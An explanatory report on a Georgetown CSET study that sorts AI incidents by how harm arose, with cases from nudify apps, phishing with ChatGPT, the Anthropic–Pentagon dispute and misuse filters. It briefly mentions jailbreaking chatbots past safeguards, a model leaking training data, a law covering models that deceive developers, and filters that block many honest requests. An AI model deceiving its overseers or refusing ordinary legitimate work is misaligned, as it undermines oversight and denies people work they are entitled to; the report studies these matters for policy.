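# Harm by design, misuse and integration harm in AI incidents

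## AI incidents, the parties involved and six routes to harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, whether or not the system malfunctioned. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study by Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts real incidents by how the harm came about, partly to work out who could have prevented it. It describes three kinds of harm that can occur without a malfunction. In harm by design, the developer built the system to do harm. In misuse, a user does harm with an ordinary tool, against the wishes of the company that made it. In integration harm, nobody wants any harm and the software works, but an organisation uses it in a setting where its normal operation hurts people.

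A "nudify" app takes a photograph of a clothed person and generates a fake nude. AI-generated nudes of high school girls circulated in a community in southern Spain, and in the summer of 2024 a juvenile court sentenced 15 of the girls' classmates to a year of probation. Fortune (2024) found the tool still online afterwards, advertised as able to "undress any photo" within seconds.

A phishing email appears to come from someone the reader trusts and is meant to trick them into giving up a password or money. Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and similar deceptions against the defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency sectors. Hoffmann classifies this case as misuse. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and drafting emails is one of its intended uses.

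Starbucks introduced a scheduling algorithm that allocated shifts according to predicted store traffic. Staff rotas changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that staff struggled to plan their finances or their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause them hardship, but it had not considered their need for predictable hours.

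These cases differ in who wanted the harm. The makers of the nudify app intended what it did to the girls, OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to help the hackers, and at Starbucks probably no one wanted any harm. The cases look much alike to the people harmed, who had no say in someone else's decision to run the software.

### Incidents, hazards and the chain of harm

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment.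 Because the definition covers development and use as well as malfunction, a scheduling tool that works perfectly can still cause an incident.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit public archive, call roughly the same thing an "issue". One of the database's examples is the finding that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, a real weakness that nobody had exploited at the time.

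Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count "near harm" as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage. An example is a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a fraudster with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, whereas California's law SB 53 also covers some cases in which an advanced model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt.

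All of these definitions need to explain when an AI system has led to harm. CSET uses the chain of harm, the series of events between the system's deployment and the harmful outcome. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require four elements for AI harm: somebody or something that suffers, a harm (or a reasonable prospect of one), an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The system's behaviour need not be the sole cause, but the link must be strong enough that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

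Under this test, Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 accident in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train ran into a wall after staff failed to engage its brakes following a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but the AI played no part in the accident. They include the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

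This test is hard to apply to the phishing case, because fraudsters wrote phishing emails long before chatbots existed and a hacker might have sent much the same message without ChatGPT. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system. That leaves room for judgement about how much faster the email must be to produce, or how much more convincing it must be, for the system to count as implicated. They also warn against treating the answer as a finding of blame. An implicated system is part of the chain of events that led to the harm, but responsibility may still lie with any of several people.

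### Developer, deployer and user

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds an AI model or system and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use under its own authority, and the user is the person who operates it or interacts with it. In Hoffmann's hypothetical example, OpenAI uses its language model GPT-5 to build a customer service chatbot for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT itself, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer.

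In her example, if a separate software firm had bought access to GPT-5 and built the insurer's chatbot, there would be two developers, one of the model and one of the application, and they might know very little about each other's work. The AI value chain is all the parties involved from training data to final effect, including the companies that host a service or process its payments.

The roles are easy to assign in two of the opening cases. The pupils in Spain were users of a service that its makers ran themselves, and the hackers were users of ChatGPT. At Starbucks, the company was the deployer, and the staff did not decide how the tool ran, though their work depended on its output. The girls in the photographs had no role in the value chain. Incident records therefore need a field for the harmed party as well as for the people who made and ran the system, and the AI Incident Database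 has one.

The sources define "deployer" differently. Atherton and McGregor define the database's deployer field to also include anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, even an attacker. A scammer who writes to victims with ChatGPT is therefore a deployer in the database and a user in Hoffmann's study. The narrower definition is much better for examining who meant harm because it separates the scammer from the insurer.

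### How Hoffmann made the study

The study is based on the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. It is modeled on aviation, where, according to the database, improvements in safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. Anyone can submit a public report, such as a news article or a court filing, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) put the latest incident number at 1618 at the end of July 2026.

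CSET had already been annotating these records for years. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the result, and a random selection went through a further quality check. CSET annotated more than 200 incidents this way, recording the type of event and the category of harm, among other things. Hoffmann then looked for recurring patterns in the chains of harm. She found errors by machines and by people, deliberate harm, and cases in which merely introducing a system into a particular setting was harmful. She derived six "mechanisms" of harm from these patterns.

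The annotated incidents were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. So Hoffmann drew 200 incidents at random and sorted them by the same six mechanisms to check whether the categories still applied to newer incidents. The categories still applied, and AI failure was the most common.

This check is useful but fairly weak. It shows that the person who devised the categories could apply them to new cases, but not that someone else would have classified the same incidents the same way, and Hoffmann reports no rate of agreement with a second reader for this stage. A random sample from the database is also not a random sample of all AI incidents, because the database depends on what journalists cover. Hoffmann suspects that unspectacular events such as integration harm are underrepresented for that reason. More than 99% of the reports were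 in English when Hoffmann and Frase looked in March 2023. Editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. The intake for mid-2026 contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton went looking for older local coverage there.

The same caution applies to the steep growth in reported incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Wider use of AI surely explains some of that growth, and more attention from reporters and editors may explain some of it too.

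### The six mechanisms

Hoffmann groups the mechanisms by whether anyone intended harm. The cases in the right-hand column all come from her study.

| Mechanism | What happens | Who means harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | The developer, and usually the user too | Nudify apps; autonomous weapons |
| Misuse | Someone does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | The user | Hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
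| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness so that the system leaks data, misbehaves or stops | The attacker | Users craft prompts that get ChatGPT past its safeguards ("jailbreaking") |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated care hours for over 19% of people in a home-care programme |
| Failure of human oversight | People meant to check the system do not notice or correct its mistakes | Nobody | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious; reviewers still declared over half of those invalid, and the UK cancelled visas |
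| Integration harm | A working system does unintended harm in the setting where someone has placed it | Nobody | The Starbucks scheduling tool |

Harm by design, misuse and integration harm can be distinguished by who, if anyone, intended the harm and whether the system worked as intended. An incident is harm by design if the developer intended the harm, and misuse if only the user did. If nobody intended the harm and the system did not work as intended, the incident is an AI failure, possibly combined with a failure of human oversight. Integration harm is also unintended, but the system works as intended and the harm comes from a poor fit between the system and its surroundings.

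The nudify app and the chatbot also worked. The app is harmful because it produces a convincing nude, and the phishing email is dangerous because ChatGPT writes fluently. Greater accuracy, the natural remedy for AI failure, would not have helped in any of the three opening cases, and it would make fake nudes and fraudulent emails harder to recognise. Hoffmann similarly writes that security measures may reduce misuse and attacks but "do nothing to address integration harms".

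Both questions are harder to answer than they look. Outsiders often can't see what someone intended. A fake nude might come from an app built for that purpose or from a general image generator that a user misused, and newspaper reports seldom contain enough detail to tell which. Intention also comes in degrees, and where Hoffmann has no evidence either way, she assumes the harm was unintended. Whether a system worked as intended depends on whose intentions count. The Starbucks tool did its task of matching staff to expected traffic, but a barista might reply that a scheduling system with no regard for the people on the schedule is a bad one. The category of integration harm uses the organisation's standard, which is the function the system's makers and owners gave it.

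The mechanisms can also occur together. People often jailbreak a chatbot in order to misuse it, which makes the incident both an attack and a misuse, and a system built to do harm can malfunction and do more harm than anyone planned. Atherton and McGregor also allow for overlap in their own, shorter list, which offers editors of the database the headings misuse, failure and security as "lenses" that may overlap. Their "misuse" includes any intentional use of AI to cause harm, whether or not the developer approved. The Starbucks case fits none of these headings well, because nobody set out to do harm, the tool did its task, and there was no attacker.

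### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed an older and still influential division in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories concern only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped bring on the war, though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

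Hoffmann's scheme makes finer distinctions than the older one. It separates deliberate harm that the developer intended from deliberate harm that only the user intended. The older scheme does not make this distinction, and neither does an earlier CSET classification, which grouped purpose-built weapons and criminals' misuse of ordinary tools under intentional harm. Hoffmann also separates accidents caused by the machine from those caused by the people who were supposed to watch it. Her category of integration harm takes the idea that a working technology can do damage and applies it at the smaller scale of one employer or one police force, where an identifiable deployer could have chosen differently.

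The scheme requires an event, so Hoffmann leaves out harms that build up without one, such as the energy consumption of AI or the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Sorting by mechanism can also miss earlier causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the car in the Uber crash had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A table of mechanisms can include the late recognition as an AI failure, but it has no row for the competition that led the engineers to disable the brake.

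## Harm by design: systems built for a harmful task

In Hoffmann's sense, a harm is by design if the developer wanted it and it occurs when the system works. The Starbucks scheduling tool caused harm while working, but its developer did not want that harm, so it does not qualify. A guided weapon is built to kill, but if it mistakes a farmer for a soldier and kills him, the death results from a recognition error, and the case is at least partly an AI failure.

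The relevant developer here is the one who built the finished product. Many nudify apps run on image models that other companies released for general use and may not have intended for this purpose.

The definition does not require the harm to be illegal, or even wrong. The category therefore includes weapons that an elected government has ordered, apps that make fake nude images of classmates, and the search rankings of some online shops.

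### Weapons and other accepted harm

Hoffmann's most obvious examples come from defence and law enforcement. Some AI systems analyse intelligence or manage battlefield information to help commanders choose targets. Autonomous weapons may use AI to navigate, recognise objects or steer just before impact. When such a weapon destroys its operator's target, the harm comes from the weapon working as designed, not from a malfunction or misuse. Armed forces have reportedly used AI-enabled systems capable of harm in the recent conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel.

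Hoffmann notes that militaries may use these systems appropriately against lawful combatants if they follow the law of armed conflict, the international rules on whom and what armed forces may attack. A strike can therefore be both lawful and harm by design, so the label alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. To judge whether anyone did wrong, we would need to know whom the weapon hit, who chose the target and under what rules.

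A soldier's deliberate use of such a weapon on civilians is harder to classify. The weapon is designed to kill, but if the developer built it for lawful combat, the soldier is acting against the developer's intentions, which is Hoffmann's definition of misuse. Asking only whether the developer intended harm misses this, because the developer intended to harm some people and not others.

### Tools sold for abuse

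Dedicated nudify apps are the largest civilian group, and their makers usually make the purpose clear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2026), in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, found ads offering to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that many of the biggest sites can also turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses.

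The operators' main defence is that they ask users to confirm, usually by ticking a box, that the person in the picture has consented. Mantzarlis's publication, Indicator, tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated image of a woman. None rejected the image because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test can't show whether a site would protect a real person, because the woman did not exist and could not have refused consent. To find out, regulators would need to see how the sites process images or test them with real photographs donated by the people in them.

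Other developers hide what their apps do. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches. When installed, each app sent a server details including where the user had come from, and the server's reply determined whether the app showed the innocent version or the explicit one. Arriving through an associated advertisement on Facebook or Instagram was apparently one trigger for the explicit version. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. The developers presumably knew that app store reviewers would object to the explicit version.

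Researchers have been measuring the market since 2023, when the firm Graphika looked at 34 providers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives figures for late 2025, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed the market more broadly in March 2026.

| Period | Sites covered | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors | Graphika, cited by Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
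| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten largest of 181 sites | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | All 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| October 2026 | Ten most-visited sites | Over 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

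The figures support a market of tens of millions of visits a month in 2026. The steep rise and later fall that the table suggests may not have happened, because the lists of sites differ and one person can make several visits. The 181 sites also include face-swapping and image-editing tools whose makers may have intended other uses, although most of the tools were advertised mainly for undressing people.

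Its income is much harder to estimate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image with credits and $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription, usually after a few free images. One site claims to have paid people who referred customers more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of the revenue. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes a much smaller case, a payment record for the app Crushmate with 4,563 successful payments, which would total about $45,600 at $9.99 each.

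*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026) gives a far larger figure, $3.9 billion in revenue for 135 nudify apps. But the project searched for terms as general as "AI photo editor" and counted apps that would undress a test photograph. The total therefore includes ordinary editing apps with weak safeguards, along with purchases in them that have nothing to do with nudifying, and is not an estimate of what dedicated nudify apps earn. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaigner's opinion piece, presents the $3.9 billion as revenue that Apple and Google made, but the project's figure is for what the apps earned.

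### When the user does not share the aim

Hoffmann writes that in harm by design, the developer's and user's intentions to cause harm are "generally aligned". A page later, when she contrasts harm by design with misuse, she drops the qualifier "generally" and attributes the intent to harm to both developer and user.

This is roughly right for weapons and for many users of nudify apps, even if the apps' operators mostly want money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue quotes a forum user who wanted a fake nude of a woman to "leak" into her group chat while she was at her most unstable. But a teenager who uploads only her own picture has no victim in mind. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used such tools on images "of themselves or others", according to *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Claims Journal,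 2026).

Online marketplaces are a much clearer exception. Hoffmann cites accusations against Amazon India and two South Korean companies, Naver and Coupang. Each runs a marketplace where outside sellers compete with its own products, and its algorithms decide which products shoppers see first. The companies allegedly rigged their search and recommendation systems to favour their own products and brands (self-preferencing). Because so many people shop on these platforms, even slightly adjusting a ranking could cost competitors a lot of sales.

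If the accusations are true, the developer intended the harm and the system worked, so both conditions are met. But the shoppers wanted a good kettle at a fair price. They didn't want to hurt the other sellers, couldn't see that anyone had altered the ranking, and may have ended up with a worse or more expensive product. The developer and *deployer* do share an aim, since they are the same company. Hoffmann's remark would be more accurate if it referred to whoever controls the system and treated the user's aim as a separate question. The definition still applies, because it depends on the developer's purpose.

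The marketplace cases also show how much the category depends on evidence about purpose. A ranking that rewards fast delivery, which shoppers may well want, will tend to favour a platform with its own warehouses. From outside, it looks much like a ranking that engineers have adjusted to push competitors down. Given Hoffmann's default assumption of no intent, the same loss of sales could count as integration harm until internal documents or testimony revealed the purpose. Lost sales alone do not establish harm, since every successful shop takes customers from its competitors. Self-preferencing counts as harm because the means are unfair, and Hoffmann bases that judgement on antitrust law, writing that a dominant platform breaks the law when it exploits its position to promote its own brand.

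### Prohibition, rules of use and audit

Hoffmann thinks the right response depends on whether society considers the intended harm acceptable or necessary. If it doesn't, governments can prohibit people from developing and deploying systems for that use. If it does, the aim is to limit the harm to what is necessary.

She recommends three measures for accepted harm. In the case of a targeting system, the armed force would first set out when its officers may rely on the machine's output. It would then assign each decision to a named role, so that an investigator can later trace who approved a strike and on what grounds. Finally, a sufficiently independent and transparent oversight body would have the authority to investigate and audit suspected violations. The audit is probably the hardest to arrange, because auditors need the records that armed forces most want to keep secret.

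Auditing also suits the marketplaces better than a new prohibition would. If antitrust law already forbids what the companies allegedly did, the difficulty is finding out whether they did it, which requires inspecting the ranking system and the decisions behind it.

The case for prohibiting nudify apps is unusually strong, because society loses almost nothing when a dedicated app is closed. In a February 2026 letter, a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban, arguing that the function "serves no good purpose". Thorn, a child-safety organisation that signed the letter, said it rarely asks for an outright ban on a technology. The European Union's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

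The main objection is to how such laws are drafted. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on free-speech grounds. Techdirt, in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), has no sympathy for xAI but thinks the law is badly written. The law's definition of "intimate parts" includes the inner thigh, and it does not require that the image be non-consensual. In September 2026 a judge ruled against xAI. According to Techdirt, the ruling was based on xAI waiting almost three months to sue, which would leave the constitutional question open. The objection is strongest against laws that define the banned system by its output, because many general tools can produce the same picture. A law aimed at tools sold for undressing people without consent would avoid much of the objection, but developers could then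 advertise their tools as something else, as the 400 disguised apps did.

### Action against the makers

In August 2024 David Chiu, the city attorney of San Francisco, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. Victims could hardly have sued on their own, since the images, according to Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, carry no marks linking them to the website that made them (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*).

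In the first settlement, in May 2025, the operator Briver LLC agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against running such sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office announced in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* that ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and that some companies that register web addresses had helped. Chiu said in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that by February 2026 the city had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three more, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the sites had shut, "at least in California".

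That is a real result for a single city, but the limit to California matters because a site that blocks Californian visitors can still serve everyone else, including people with photographs of Californians. A default judgment against a foreign company may also be hard to collect.

In *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a suit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, which it held responsible for a group of apps called CrushAI, including Crushmate. In the filing, which Bellingcat obtained, Meta alleged that Joy Timeline had placed over 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules, and asked for $289,200 and an injunction against further ads. Joy Timeline had issued shares worth HK$100, or about $12.80.

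Bellingcat also found it hard to identify Crushmate's maker. Apple's store listed a different company, Soul friendship HK Limited, as the developer. The same two people owned both companies, with 90% and 10% of the shares in one and the reverse in the other. A third company, in mainland China, had applied for the Crushmate trademark. At least 23 web domains used the Crushmate name, and by mid-June 2025 all of them were offline or under maintenance. Meta's lawsuit was probably not the cause. Meta announced it in June, but someone who replied from Crushmate's support address said the team had decided to close "several months" before Congress passed a law in April against publishing such images.

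### Pressure on advertisers, stores, payment firms and hosts

Nudify ads continued to run on Meta's platforms after the CrushAI suit. The Next Web (2026) reports that researchers counted 4,215 more in the three months after the company announced new detection technology. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Indicator found a further 11,336 that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but at least 5,909 promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. These ads are the best evidence that known services return to the platforms or never fully leave. Meta says that criminals keep adapting their tactics. This is surely true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why ads for domains already reported to the company got through.

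App stores have followed a similar course. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after an earlier Tech Transparency Project report, *Dangerous by Design*. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still easily found nudify apps in both stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. In July, however, Chiu wrote to both companies demanding that they remove 13 apps, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*. By October, the Tech Transparency Project had found its 135 apps, using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but the project also tried terms like "face swap" and "AI kiss". Apps kept working on the test phones after the stores removed them. Three days after the project asked Apple for comment, Apple updated its guidelines to explicitly ban apps that generate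 non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rules on hidden features.

Even a thorough clean-up of stores and ads might not reduce use much. Chad Steel, who led the George Mason survey, points out that many teenagers already know how to reach the services through messaging apps or directly on the web. Traffic data fit this view. For the ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, 52.5% of visits were direct and 25% came from unpaid search results, compared with 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display ads. These shares probably understate the effect of advertising, because someone who finds a site through an ad and later types the address counts as a direct visitor.

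Payment firms are in a better position to hurt the business, since nearly all its income comes from users. The institute found the names or code of Square, Stripe and PayPal on dozens of the 181 sites, but did not confirm that the sites could take payments through them. A closer look at 28 sites showed how operators get around the banks. Some offer a "pay by card" button that sends the money through a cryptocurrency intermediary. At least four accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's internal currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site recruits "dealers" to accept customers' money in their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

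Many of the sites rely on the same few technical suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181, and Namecheap had registered 65 of the addresses. A few companies could therefore disrupt much of the market at once, but operators can quickly set the sites up again elsewhere because they run on standard software. Many operators also run several domains, apparently as a hedge against takedowns. The institute concludes that lasting disruption would probably require several suppliers to act together. They had not done so by 2 December 2026, when Indicator could still reach nine of the ten most-visited sites from Germany and Italy and found that the sites continued to rely on companies such as Cloudflare and Google.

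Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU make this cooperation compulsory. App stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have a duty to check whom they serve, with liability on the British "failure to prevent" model. Search engines would have to drop every result for a domain once the authorities had seized it. These duties would fall on companies that never wanted the harm. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about it, which is a reason to notify companies first and give them a deadline. Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse for a company that has already received a list of the domains.

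## Misuse: a user turns a system against its purpose

Hoffmann uses "misuse" for cases in which only the user or operator intends harm. The system is usually valuable to other people. If governments shut down ChatGPT because some hackers use it to write phishing emails, everyone else would lose it too.

Using a system for something other than its purpose is often harmless. A customer might get a shop's service chatbot to write a limerick, which its developer never planned, but nobody is worse off. Homework is less clear-cut, because a student who has a chatbot write an essay may learn less. Hoffmann mentions this self-inflicted harm but leaves it out of her category, which covers only malicious misuse. EU law's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and covers any use outside the intended purpose that the developer could have expected, even without bad intent.

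### Misuse and attacks

An attacker makes a system do something it should not do, whereas someone who misuses a system asks for something it would do for anyone. For example, a hacker who has ChatGPT draft a polite email to an accountant is misusing the system, not attacking it. Hoffmann's examples of attacks include an investigation in which ChatGPT leaked phone numbers and addresses from its training data, and experiments showing that flaws in Tesla's autopilot could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Most attacks in the AI Incident Database are experiments like these, with no real-world harm.

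A hacker who jailbreaks a chatbot to have it write malware both bypasses its safeguards and misuses it. A developer who fixed every jailbreak would prevent that case, but not misuse that needs no jailbreak, such as asking a chatbot for an ordinary-looking email and using it to defraud an accountant.

General-purpose models account for more of the misuse in the database than specialised systems do, because they perform many tasks well. But people also misuse systems that do only one thing. Google's image search matches the words in a query to the words beside pictures on web pages. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller", and anyone who searched for that phrase then saw the ovens first. The trick worked especially well because no such product exists, so there were no pictures of a real one to appear instead.

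TikTok sometimes removes a video automatically once enough users have flagged it, whether or not it breaks any rule. Right-wing trolls exploited this by reporting videos from influencers from minority groups. Winning an appeal doesn't fully undo the damage, because penalties grow with the number of flags a creator receives and can end in the loss of the account.

Hoffmann counts both cases as misuse, though they come close to attacks because the groups fed the systems false information to get a bad result. Her classification makes sense if the test is whether the algorithm did its normal job, since image search matched words to pictures and TikTok's system counted flags. But the people who labelled the ovens were hardly "users" of image search, since they only had to publish the pictures and wait for others to search. The label probably matters little for prevention here, because TikTok could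 have a person check a wave of reports before removing the video, whether the trolls' reports count as misuse or as an attack.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

Hoffmann's definition depends on the developer's intent, which makes it awkward to apply when the user is a government that says it is acting within the law. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one (for example, it allowed offensive cyber operations), but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

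In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He relied on two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results.

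On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

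On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

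The judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the two prohibited uses would be misuse. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance despite the policy, it would have acted against the developer's intentions, which is half of Hoffmann's definition of misuse. The other half is an intention to do harm, and the department would presumably reply that lawful surveillance protects people. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the same surveillance would have been within the agreed terms and no longer misuse, even though its effect on the Americans under surveillance would have been the same.

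This is a weakness in the definition, because the classification of harm to a third party then depends on a contract between two organisations. Incident records would be clearer if they noted separately whether the user broke the developer's terms and whether the use wronged anyone. The terms would still matter for other purposes, such as when a company defends itself in court by arguing that a customer misused its product.

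Autonomous weapons raise a different problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. If Claude selected the wrong target, the death would be an AI failure that neither the company nor the department wanted, made possible by a use the developer had prohibited.

A breach would also have been very hard for Anthropic to detect. Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Katsas's concern about a shutdown doesn't necessarily depend on such access, since a model's training can lead it to refuse a task, but the two uses at issue were restricted only in writing.

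### Why a model often cannot recognise misuse

A developer who can see every request may still miss the harmful ones. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, uses phishing to explain why. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, but a real colleague might send the same message. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

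Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful whatever the user does with it, and give AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader objected. A model cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented, so it can avoid making non-consensual images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this trade-off is worthwhile, but that refusing to write emails would not be.

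Their title therefore overstates their argument. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects to the generalisation, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. The intimate-image example supports O'Keefe's view, because a refusal built into the model can be worthwhile even when the model can't identify which requests are harmful.

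The argument that a model lacks context is also weaker for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Scanning a company's network, trying passwords and copying files gives a model much more evidence of what is going on than writing one email does. That evidence still may not show whether the company hired the user to test its security by breaking in.

### The misuse-use trade-off

Measures against misuse usually prevent some legitimate use too, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2023) calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to write an email comes from a fraudster, and that a filter blocks 90% of the fraudulent requests but also 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 fraudulent ones and 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for each fraudulent one. That tradeoff is poor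 for emails, which a fraudster can write by hand, but it might be acceptable for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic.

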